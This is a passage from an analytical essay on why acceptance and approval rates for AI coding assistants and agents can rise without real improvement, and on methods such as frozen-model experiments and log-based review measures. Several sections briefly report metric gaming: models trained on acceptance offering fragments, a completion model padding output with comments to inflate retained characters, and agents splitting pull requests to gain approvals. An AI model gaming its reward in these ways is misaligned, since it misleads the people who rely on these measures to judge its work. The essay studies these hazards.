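Counting per opportunity can also mislead, because what users are shown affects how many opportunities arise. In JetBrains' Kotlin test, the second model blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think that users changed how they worked and so created more opportunities. Longer suggestions can have the opposite effect. A programmer who accepts ten lines at once skips the pauses they would have made while typing them, and each pause might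 have been an opportunity.

It therefore helps to also report acceptances per hour of active coding and the share of new code that comes from the assistant. Neither is reliable alone, since short suggestions inflate the hourly count and verbose code inflates the share. But if the acceptance rate rises and neither of these measures changes, the cause is probably a change in what the assistant displays.

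A filter can also hide a drop in users' standards. If users become laxer, suggestions that had a 20% chance of acceptance might now have a 27% chance. An assistant with a 25% threshold will start to show them once its predictions reflect the change. These suggestions are less likely than average to be accepted, so showing them offsets part of the rise in the acceptance rate that laxer users would have caused, but acceptance per opportunity would still go up.

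### When acceptance becomes the reward

Hiding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone, and so can offering shorter ones, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out. If each line has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-line suggestion is right 80% of the time and a five-line suggestion only 33% of the time. A model trained to maximise acceptance may therefore suggest fragments even when it could have written the whole function.

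Mozannar and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with correct solutions. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion, then used it to score every possible opening of each solution, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete answer. Each candidate matched the correct solution up to the point where it stopped, so the complete answer would have been the most useful.

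When the model was given only the problem description, its highest-scoring candidates were of all lengths. Once the existing code included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring candidate was in the shortest fifth of possible lengths for more than 60 of the problems, and was a single token for at least 40. An assistant that chose suggestions by these scores would often offer a single token when a correct function was available.

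In a 2023 preprint of *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it were the two most important predictors of acceptance. The researchers note that Copilot's suggestions may have been short to begin with, which could have biased the model they trained on them. A company can check whether a change in length explains a rise in acceptance by comparing acceptance rates among suggestions of similar length before and after an update.

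GitHub acknowledged this problem in October 2025, when it announced a new completion model with a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted characters that stayed in the code. If both figures are relative to the number of suggestions shown, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the code (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07). Shorter suggestions are therefore unlikely to explain the higher acceptance rate.

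It doesn't rule out a change in how often Copilot made suggestions. GitHub tracks this in its tests, but the announcement gives no figure, so the calculation for Cursor cannot be repeated here. Retained characters are also an imperfect target, because they reward length. GitHub says an early version of the model wrote overlong completions with too many comments, and that the company had to add penalties to stop this.

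### Display times and other counting rules

Many suggestions disappear almost at once because the user keeps typing. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeCompose, Meta's internal coding assistant. Meta counted a suggestion only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the developer had a chance to see and understand it. By this measure, developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions.

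Leaving out suggestions that disappear within 750 milliseconds is sensible, but introducing this rule halfway through a series would create a false rise in the acceptance rate. If 143 of the 1,000 suggestions in the running example disappear that quickly and users accept none of them, leaving them out raises the rate from 30% to 35% (300 of 857). A faster model can also change how many suggestions stay visible long enough to count, even if the limit stays the same.

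A strictly applied minimum display time also excludes acceptances made in less than 750 milliseconds. Users can hardly have read those suggestions closely, so a company worried that users are checking suggestions less carefully should count these acceptances separately. Otherwise, as users get into the habit of pressing Tab immediately, the data will omit some of the evidence of that habit.

Repeated suggestions cause a similar difficulty. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a test in which the editor stopped showing suggestions again after the user had ignored them. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, although the model was unchanged. If the log counts every reappearance as a new suggestion, a change like this raises the acceptance rate.

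The paper also describes a model that can propose several related edits at once, such as renaming a variable in three places. The editor shows the next edit as soon as the user accepts the previous one, so one correct prediction could count as three acceptances. Pull requests can have the same problem. An agent that splits its work into three small pull requests may get three approvals where it used to get one.

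In all these cases, the company can correct the comparison by keeping the raw events, including when each suggestion appeared and disappeared and what the user did, and calculating the acceptance rate for both periods by the same rules. The same method works for definitions of acceptance that subtract later edits. If the old events no longer exist, the company can run the old and new rules side by side for a few weeks and measure the difference.

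### A different mix of users and tasks

Suppose that experienced users of an assistant accept 40% of its suggestions and newcomers accept 20%. If each group sees half of the suggestions, the overall acceptance rate is 30%. If experienced users come to see 75% of the suggestions, the overall rate rises to 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%, although each group's own rate is unchanged.

The size of such an effect is the change in a group's share of suggestions multiplied by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, here 25% of 20 points, or 5 points. The rate would rise just as much if the users stayed the same and the experienced ones wrote enough extra code to change the share of suggestions by the same amount.

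This arithmetic also helps to judge which differences are worth correcting. At Meta, acceptance ranged from 17% for Rust to 22% for Python and Hack. Moving a quarter of all suggestions from JavaScript, at 18%, to Python would raise the overall rate by only one point. Murali and colleagues introduced CodeCompose language by language, starting with Python, so the mix of languages shifted during the rollout. But that alone could hardly have produced a five-point rise.

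Differences between people and projects may matter more. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* analysed about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects at a technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with higher acceptance rates in the previous week. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ appreciably in most features of the immediate situation, including suggestion length and time of day.

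The company can correct for changes in its mix of users by following a fixed cohort. It selects everyone who saw at least, say, 100 suggestions both before and after the update, then averages the change in each person's acceptance rate. This removes the effect of people joining and leaving. It also prevents a few heavy users from dominating the result, because each person counts equally.

But the people in a fixed cohort gain experience. If half of the newcomers in the example become experienced users and begin to accept 40% of suggestions, the share of experienced users rises from 50% to 75%, and the cohort's acceptance rate rises by the full five points. This is a real change in what those people accept, and the company needs to know whether they have learned to get better suggestions or stopped checking them.

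The other method is reweighting, which statisticians call direct standardisation. The company divides suggestions into groups, such as experienced users writing Python tests, and calculates the acceptance rate of each group in each period. It then averages the group rates using the same shares for both periods:

adjusted rate = sum over groups of (fixed share × acceptance rate in that group)

With shares fixed at 50/50, the rate in the first example is 30% both before and after, so the rise disappears. Reweighting can even reverse a trend. In the following case, both groups accept fewer suggestions than before, but the overall rate still rises from 30% to 35%:

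| | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 50% | 40% | 85% | 38% |
| Newcomers | 50% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Overall | | 30% | | 35% |
| Overall, with shares fixed at 50/50 | | 30% | | 28% |

The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition can split the rise into a part due to changes in the mix of groups and a part due to changes within groups. Unlike the split between good and bad suggestions, this split requires no expert judgments, because the logs contain all the numbers needed to calculate it.

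Grouping users by their acceptance rate in the first period is a mistake, because some of the high rates will have been due to luck and will fall in the second. Using their rate from an earlier period is safer. If a group exists in only one period, such as users of a newly supported language, the company should report it separately because there is nothing to compare it with.

The groups should also not depend on the update. *Predicting Developer Acceptance* found that accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the programming software, and it used the software version as a stand-in for the AI model version. Holding the mix of software versions constant would remove some of the effect of changing the model, which is what the company wants to measure. Task groups can also depend on the update. If a better assistant encourages people to use it for difficult database work, where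 they accept a smaller share of suggestions, the unadjusted rate will understate the improvement in the tasks they already used it for.

### If the rise survives

Suppose the rate still goes from 30% to 35% among the same users on the same kinds of work, with the same display and counting rules. Users may be accepting more because the suggestions improved (Case A), because they lowered their standard (Case B) or because the errors became more plausible (Case C). Reweighting cannot show which explanation is correct, because each can raise acceptance within every group.

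Some changes in the mix will also remain, because the company can only hold constant what it recorded. Two tasks logged as Python tests may differ greatly in difficulty, and if the second period contained more routine work, users would be right to accept more suggestions. A randomised test avoids this problem by giving the old and new models to similar users at the same time. But even then, a higher acceptance rate for the new model could mean that its suggestions are better or that its mistakes are harder to notice.

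## Holding the suggestions fixed to see whether users have changed

An ordinary randomised test compares two models over the same weeks. To find out whether users have changed, a company instead needs to compare the same model at different dates. It can do this by keeping an old version of the assistant, the frozen model, in use after the update.

### The frozen-model experiment

Before the update, the company saves the old model and everything else that shapes a suggestion, including the code that gathers context from the user's files, the display rules and the delay before a suggestion appears. After the update, the software sends a small random share of requests, say 1%, to the frozen model and the rest to the new one. Suggestions from both look the same in the editor, and users don't know which model they are seeing. The company logs results for both models over the same months by the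 same rules, then compares the frozen model's acceptance rate at the end with its rate at the start.

In the running example, the results would be:

| | Frozen model, start | Frozen model, end | New model, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (better suggestions) | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Case B (lower standard) | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Case C (more plausible errors) | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Mixed | 30% | 33% | 35% |

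In Case B, users have lowered their standard for everything, so they accept more of the old model's suggestions too. In Cases A and C, they accept the old suggestions at the same rate as before. A rise in acceptance in the frozen arm is therefore evidence that users have changed. A flat rate is consistent with both Case A and Case C, so it isn't evidence that the new suggestions are better.

In the mixed result, changes in users account for three of the five points and changes in the suggestions account for two. Those two points could come from better suggestions, errors that look more plausible, or both.

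The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition attributed all five points of Case C to users. The frozen model correctly attributes them to the suggestions, and nobody has to grade suggestions first. The two methods give similar answers when users and suggestions both change a little. In the earlier example, where π rose to 0.45 and users relaxed their standards slightly, the decomposition divided the rise evenly. The frozen model's acceptance rate would end at 32.4%, which attributes 2.4 points to users and 2.6 to the suggestions.

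A small arm is enough if the assistant has many users. With n frozen suggestions in each of two months, and acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the change is about:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If users see a million suggestions a month, a 1% share of frozen suggestions gives a sample of 10,000, and a rise in acceptance from 30% to 33% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. With only 1,000 frozen suggestions a month, the margin is about four points, so the same rise could easily be due to chance. These margins assume that every suggestion is independent, but a few heavy users may supply much of the sample, which makes the real margin wider.

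A company that thinks of this experiment only after its acceptance rate has risen can still run it if it kept the old model. It already has that model's original acceptance rate in its logs, and it can measure the model's acceptance rate now by using it again for 1% of requests.

The company could instead keep a random 1% of users on the old model. Their acceptance rate would show a general change in users, such as a response to managers' targets for AI use. But it wouldn't show any carelessness that comes from using the new model, because these users have never used it.

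### Comparing users with different histories

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how engineers at Google isolated the effect of users' past experience with search ads on their behaviour. Users who see many poor ads may stop clicking on ads generally ("ads blindness"), and users who see good ones may click more ("ads sightedness"). A long test that shows one group different ads cannot isolate this learning by itself, because the difference in clicks reflects both the ads being shown and the habits users have learned. The effect of the ads being shown is often much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other updates. The engineers found it "basically impossible" to adjust for those shifts by statistical modelling.

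For a period after the test, both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what they had seen during the test. Both groups had also seen the same ads before the test, as a check that they started out alike.

In a switch-back design for a coding assistant, the company gives the old model to half of its users and the new one to the other half for three months, then gives everyone the old model for two weeks. If the users who return from the new model accept 33% of suggestions and the others accept 30%, experience with the new model has raised acceptance by three percentage points. A holiday or a release deadline during those two weeks affects both groups, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

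The company has to wait three months for that answer. To follow learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues drew a new random sample of browsers each day from a large pool that normally saw the ordinary ads. They showed that day's sample the changed ads and compared it with the group that had been seeing them all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day but had different histories. They repeated this for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

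These studies found that users reacted strongly to the number of ads on smartphones, which led Google to cut that number by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes both blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked. Good earlier suggestions may likewise make users of a coding assistant more willing to accept later ones.

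A crossed design measures the suggestions and the experience together. The company takes users who have just received the new model and users who have had it for three months, and shows both groups a random mixture of suggestions from the two models:

| | Users new to the updated model | Users with three months' experience of it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's suggestions | 30% | 33% |
| New model's suggestions | 32% | 35% |

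Here the new suggestions add two points in each group, and experience adds three points with each model. But the two effects may depend on each other. If experienced users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions instead of 33%, experience would have changed only how they treat the new model's suggestions. They may have learned which tasks it handles well, or stopped reading suggestions in its familiar style. If the company ran only a frozen arm, the acceptance rate there would stay at 30%, and the company would credit all five points to the suggestions, although three came from experience.

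Crossed designs need many users. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, examine a staggered version in which a company moves one group after another to a new product and compares early and late arrivals in the same week. Each additional week of measurement requires another group, so every group is smaller. In a simulated 14-day experiment with a true learning rate of 0.33, the staggered design produced an estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, so the estimate was practically uninformative.

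They prefer a difference-in-differences estimate, which needs only two groups:

learned effect = (change over time in the new-model group) − (change over time in the old-model group)

In the same simulation, this method estimated the rate at 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. Sadeghi and colleagues caution that it counts a seasonal effect as learning if the season affects the two groups differently. It is also a poor test for a general fall in standards. If the old-model group goes from 30% to 33% and the new-model group from 32% to 35%, the estimated effect is zero, although both groups now accept three percentage points more. The formula subtracts the change in the old-model group, which is the change a company worried about standards needs to see.

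The same paper gives a reason to distrust data from the first days after an update. Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with a button for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but the increase on the new button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were clicking because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early. Programmers may also accept unfamiliar suggestions to see what they do, so a company should track the acceptance rate week by week and wait for it to settle.

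### Unchanged exams and re-marked scripts

Education researchers have had to separate better work from more lenient judges for much longer. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) compared American students due to finish high school in 1992 with those due to finish in 2004. The share of college entrants who completed a degree rose from 48.7% to 52.5%. The later entrants had somewhat weaker mathematics scores before college but averaged higher first-year grades, 2.65 against 2.44 on a four-point scale. In a statistical decomposition, higher grades accounted for 95% of the rise in completion, though the researchers warn against reading that figure as causal.

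Grades could have risen because students learned more or because instructors marked more generously. To find out which, Denning and colleagues used records from a public liberal arts college where two required science courses reused their final exams. In each course, 9 of the 12 exams from 2001 to 2012 were identical to an exam from another year, and machines or teams of instructors marked them. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.053 to 0.060 points a year, or more than half a grade point over the period. Performance on the exams stayed about the same, according to Education Next's *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs*.

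The exam score corresponds to the quality of a suggestion, and the course grade to the user's decision about it. The evidence for easier grading is strong but not complete, because the final exam counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade and students may have improved in the rest of their coursework. Leaked exams are a less likely explanation. If later students had seen the questions, they would have known less than earlier students with the same score, and would have received lower grades under an unchanged standard.

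Testing programmes can check their markers more directly. They mix essays from an earlier year with the current ones and have the current markers score them all without seeing the old marks. If the old essays now receive higher marks, the markers have become more lenient, since the essays cannot have improved.

A company could copy this method by storing a few hundred suggestions with the surrounding code. It would ask one random sample of users which suggestions they would accept now, and ask another sample the same question a year later. This holds the suggestions fixed word for word, which a frozen model does not. But people who know they are in a study and are reviewing someone else's code with no deadline may read more carefully than they do at work, so their answers could stay the same even if users had become less careful in their everyday work.

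### Better requests to the same model

A frozen model's suggestions depend on what the user has already written, so they can improve as users learn to write clearer comments or to break up a task.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much users' own adjustments can contribute. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image by describing it in words, and the best performers earned a bonus. The researchers scored each result by its similarity to the target.

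People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. The researchers then ran the descriptions that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which separates two sources of improvement:

model effect = (old descriptions, new model) − (old descriptions, old model)

prompting effect = (new descriptions, new model) − (old descriptions, new model)

The model effect accounted for 51% of the improvement, and the prompting effect, which came from what people wrote, accounted for 49%. None of the improvement came from more lenient judging, because a computer calculated the similarity.

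A similar effect could account for the whole user part of the mixed result. If better comments raise the frozen model's π from 0.40 to 0.46, while H and F stay at 0.60 and 0.10, its acceptance rate is 33% even though no users have lowered their standards. The effect could also run the other way, because habits that suit the new model may not suit the old one. Jahani and colleagues cite research in which prompts that worked well with one version of a model did worse with the next.

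Acceptance of a frozen model's suggestions can rise because users write better requests or bring it easier work. To check for this, a company can run the frozen model on a sample of requests from the first month and a sample from the last, and have experts grade both sets of suggestions. If the later suggestions are better, these changes explain at least some of the rise.

The image study also shows why the company must freeze the surrounding software along with the model. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its standard setting, in which another model, GPT-4, rewrote each description before image generation. This hidden rewriting removed 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2.

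### How the frozen arm can mislead

Users' work changes even if their standards don't. A programming team may adopt a library that did not exist when the old model was trained, and the frozen model's suggestions for it will often be wrong. If this lowers the frozen arm's acceptance rate by three points while lower standards raise it by three, the rate stays at 30% and the company misses the change in standards. Comparing only the kinds of work that occur in both periods reduces the problem but does not remove it.

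Users cannot tell which model produced a suggestion, so they carry habits formed on the new model over to the frozen one and apply the same standard to both. They can have a good reason for lowering that standard. Users who adjust fully to a rise in π from 0.40 to 0.50, as in the earlier example, accept 43% of the new model's suggestions and about 37% of the frozen model's. A company running the experiment would then attribute seven of the thirteen points to users, but it would be wrong to respond by warning them about carelessness.

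Contrast with newer suggestions can instead lower the frozen model's acceptance rate. People who are used to good suggestions may reject one from the old model that they would have accepted a year ago, so the rate could stay flat or fall even while they check new suggestions less. The risk is greater if users can recognise the old model by its slower responses or shorter completions.

Keeping a small group of users on the old model throughout helps with both problems, because they have no experience of the new model to carry over or to compare the old one with. If they still accept 30% of the old model's suggestions while everyone else accepts 37%, the extra seven points come from having used the new model. If their rate has risen to 33% while everyone else's is 30%, contrast with the new model may be hiding a general fall in standards.

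The groups must also stay separate. Sadeghi and colleagues note that people who use several devices or clear their cookies can end up in the wrong group, and that users can influence one another. Requiring a login largely prevents the wrong assignments. Influence is harder to prevent among programmers, who edit the same files and pick up each other's habits, so it may be better to assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to a model.

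This method requires keeping the old model in use for some requests or some users. In Case A, if 1% of requests go to the old model, users lose about one good suggestion per 1,000 shown, which few would notice. Users who have only the old model lose 100 per 1,000, month after month. Some of them may switch to another tool, and their departure can itself raise the group's acceptance rate. An old model may also recommend code with security flaws discovered after its release, and the company should block those suggestions even though this disturbs the comparison.

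The company can limit these drawbacks by replacing the frozen model every year or so. It freezes a newer version, runs it alongside the old one for a month or two, and then retires the old one. It measures the change in the acceptance rate on the old model up to the overlap and on the new model from then on, and adds the two changes.

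## Reading scrutiny from review time, comments and silent approvals

A frozen model can show that users accept more of the same suggestions than they used to, but not whether they read them less closely or expect less of them. A company that didn't keep its old model can't run this comparison at all. Ordinary logs also provide evidence, because checking takes time and often leaves a record, such as a comment or a test run. These logs are easy to collect and go back years, but most of what they record also changes when the work under review gets better.

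### What the logs record

An editor can log how long a suggestion was on screen before the user accepted it. A review platform such as GitHub records when a pull request was opened, when each review arrived, and whether the reviewer approved, requested changes or only commented. A silent approval is an approval without a written comment.

| Trace | Effect of less scrutiny | Other causes of the same change |
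|---|---|---|
| Time before accepting | Shorter | Familiar code, shorter suggestions, more skilled readers |
| Time from opening a pull request to its review | Shorter, if reading takes up much of it | A shorter queue |
| Comments | Fewer | Fewer faults, or an automated reviewer that has already raised them |
| Requests for changes | Fewer | Fewer faults |
| Silent approvals | More | Better code, or discussion that moved to a call |
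| Tests started by the user | Fewer | Tests that the agent or a server already runs |

A request for changes is fairly good evidence that somebody read the code, since the reviewer had to find something to object to. A silent approval is evidence of very little, because it looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour and found nothing wrong or never opened the files. Silent approvals can also hold steady while written feedback declines, as happened at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

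Much careful checking leaves no trace. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review the code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff (a display of the lines that changed), and 38% relied on automated tests. A server can log that someone opened a diff, but comparing code with requirements happens mostly in the reviewer's head.

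How carefully developers review code is also a poor predictor of how carefully they check an agent's permission requests. Agents often ask permission before they run a command or read a file. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. A company that sees thorough comments on its pull requests therefore can't assume that the people who wrote them also read the permission requests.

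### Four hundred reviewers of agent pull requests

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to detect falling scrutiny from such traces. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and compared the two halves.

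The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early reviews to 36.8% in the late ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, from first reviews to latest. Approval was 27.9% in the first group and 42.4% in the last. This gap is wider because it compares only the two ends of the same rise. The first five groups average about 29% and the last five about 37%.

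Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. The share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But the median time between the opening of a pull request and the review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half.

Yu and colleagues also found that the more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.556, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many.

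The researchers consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, combined with a heavier workload. They argue that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before, and the comments suggest that inspection became less thorough.

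### What the controls can rule out

Agents and their users both changed during 2025, so Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. The coefficient for experience was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for date was positive for only 46%, and the average effect of date was close to zero.

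This is weak evidence that time didn't matter. A person's count of past reviews and the date always rise together, so a model of one person can separate their effects only if that person reviewed at an uneven pace. The median reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews. Comparing newcomers with experienced reviewers in the same week and the same repositories would be more informative. Google made a similar comparison between people with different histories of seeing ads.

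The median size of pull requests stayed flat, which rules out the simple explanation that they became easier to approve because they got smaller. But size is a weak proxy for difficulty, because a ten-line change to a payment system can be harder to judge than 500 lines of routine tests. It is an even weaker proxy for quality, since a working function and a broken one can be the same length.

Across all repeat reviewers, approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for OpenAI's Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Only the Copilot change was clearly different from zero. Among people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, because an improvement in one agent would have raised approval for that agent alone.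 But they also report that all four agents received updates during 2025, and approval would have risen for each agent if they had improved together. The comparison includes only 75 pairs of a reviewer and an agent, and the researchers call it underpowered.

The best control is a set of 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests, which Yu and colleagues collected from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% versus 37.8%). By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all pull requests.

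This counts against a general drop in standards, but better agents would also produce a rise confined to agents. So would a change in how developers divide tasks between agents and people. If developers began to give the easy tasks to agents and keep the hard ones, approval would rise for agents and fall for people, even if nobody's code or standards had changed.

### Why fewer comments do not show less reading

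The number of comments depends on how many faults there are as well as on how many the reviewer raises:

comments per review = faults per review × share of faults that the reviewer raises

Suppose pull requests have two faults on average and reviewers raise half of them, which gives one comment per review. A 22% fall in comments, to 0.78 per review, could mean that reviewers still raise half the faults but the average has dropped to 1.56. It could equally mean that the average is still two and reviewers raise only 39% of them.

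If users left one comment on every suggestion they refused, comments would fall from 700 to 650 per 1,000 suggestions after the update in all three cases of the running example. In Case C, where the errors look more plausible, users might read as closely as before and still find less to comment on. That is a realistic possibility, since 51% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said problems in plausible-looking code were difficult to spot.

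The correlation of −0.556 has the same weakness. Some reviewers will have worked on projects where the agents improved a lot, and others on projects where they hardly did. The first group would approve more and comment less, and the second would change little. Better code would therefore produce a strong negative correlation, just as habit would.

Part of the correlation may also come from how reviews are recorded. Besides approving or requesting changes, a reviewer can submit a review that only comments. Based on the published percentages, these reviews fell from about 61% of the total in the first experience group to 52% in the last. They nearly always contain a comment, whereas an approval need not. If approvals had no inline comments and every other review had 1.4, the shift towards approvals would by itself reduce the average from 1.01 to 0.81. Approvals sometimes include comments, so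 the real effect is probably smaller, but the fall in comments is still not evidence of lower scrutiny independent of the rise in approvals.

The approval rate is also calculated per review rather than per pull request. If every pull request ended with one approval, a rate of 27.9% would mean about 3.6 reviews per pull request, and 42.4% would mean about 2.4. An agent that needed fewer rounds of correction could raise the rate that much even if no more pull requests were approved. The number of rounds is no easier to interpret than the number of comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to more careful reviewing or to worse code.

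Yu and colleagues show that regular reviewers approved a larger share of agents' work and wrote less about it. Habit is a plausible reason, but better code would explain the data about equally well. They acknowledge the main gap, writing that "we lack a direct measure of agent code quality over time" and that the rise in approval would be rational if the agents really improved.

### Waiting time and reading time

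The median latency rose 3.5 times, although reviewers who had stopped reading closely might be expected to finish sooner. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer and that reviewers then spent less time on them. The longer wait is likely, but the shorter review time is a guess because the data don't measure time spent reading.

Latency is a nearly useless measure of reading because reading takes up so little of it. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on a pull request and the latency is 3.9 hours, the pull request spends the other 3 hours and 44 minutes waiting. Halving the reading time would cut latency by only 2%. A pull request that an agent opens at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, however carefully the reviewer then reads it.

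Waiting times can also grow quickly when reviewers are busy. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random:

average time from arrival to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can handle ten pull requests a day and receives seven will finish each one, on average, a third of a day after it arrives. If nine arrive each day, the average latency triples to a full day, although the reviewer spends as long on each pull request as before. Long latency is therefore better evidence of a backlog than of care or carelessness. Reviewers may skim when they have a backlog, but showing that they did requires separate evidence.

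The time between when a suggestion appears and when the user presses Tab is closer to reading time, at least for short completions. But a long time doesn't prove close reading, because the user may have been answering a message while the suggestion was on screen. A short time may also reflect skill. Someone who has reviewed fifty database queries from the same assistant knows which line usually goes wrong and looks there first, so their reading time would fall while they caught as many errors as before, or more.

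Only very short review times are informative on their own. Most adults read about four words of ordinary prose a second, so a writer who accepts a new 100-word paragraph after two seconds has not read all of it. A company that counts very fast acceptances separately should set the time limit by the length of the text. If the share of these acceptances rises from 5% to 15% while the length and display of suggestions stay the same, unread acceptances have probably become more common. The count is a minimum for unread acceptances because it misses people who wait ten seconds without reading. It also doesn't show whether the skipped text contained any problems.

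### Comments and coverage across open source

Other studies of open-source projects have found falling comment counts, but their conclusions differ on whether oversight is weakening. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 repositories for AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable marks in these projects, with October 2025 to June 2026. In that first quarter, human reviewers left 3.96 inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with detectable AI use (36% of the original rate) and 1.82 for all others (46%).

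Over the same period, people still reviewed nearly 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. They reviewed about 71% of the AI-assisted ones in June 2026, though this gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. Reviewers were therefore still checking most changes, but they had far more code to read and wrote much less per line of it.

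The fall in comments per line overstates the change. Going by the published totals, the average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments per pull request fell from 1.45 to 1.10. Comments fell by about a quarter per pull request, compared with 54% per line. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to comment on. But if most of the extra lines were real code, reviewers had more to check in each pull request, and the fall per pull request understates the change.

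Comments also fell for changes without detectable AI use. Reviewers under pressure may have spent less effort on all reviews. Some of these changes probably contained AI-written code, because the detection methods miss inline completions and any tool that leaves no marker. Automated reviewers are another possible cause, since a person has less reason to point out a missing test if a bot has already done so.

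*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such bots are. In the AIDev dataset, which Yu and colleagues also used, AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests in a comparable set of repositories. A fall in human comments could therefore partly mean that agents needed fewer instructions. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), so a count of them mixes detailed criticism with courtesies.

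In the same study, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The researchers note that a maintainer may have inspected the code without commenting, and they warn against treating their figures as proof of reduced oversight.

Review coverage may be rising. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of 2,860 repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Among the agents' merged pull requests, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written ones.

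Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe, but both results could be true, because the first concerns whether anybody reviewed the work and the second concerns what regular reviewers did when they reviewed it. Wider coverage can also make reviewers look careless when they aren't. Suppose a project used to merge simple changes without review and now has someone approve each of them after a quick look. The approval rate rises and comments per review fall, although people are checking more of the code than before. Most of the increase in coverage came after Yu and colleagues' study period, so it probably doesn't explain their result, but it could easily distort a later comparison.

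Whether independent review appears to rise or fall can depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. The developer who asked an agent for a change is often the only person who examines it. Agents' changes get independent review more often than human changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if they count as the author. A company should settle this before it compares two periods, because the developer may be well informed about the change but has an interest in seeing it merged.

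### Some developers check less and others check more

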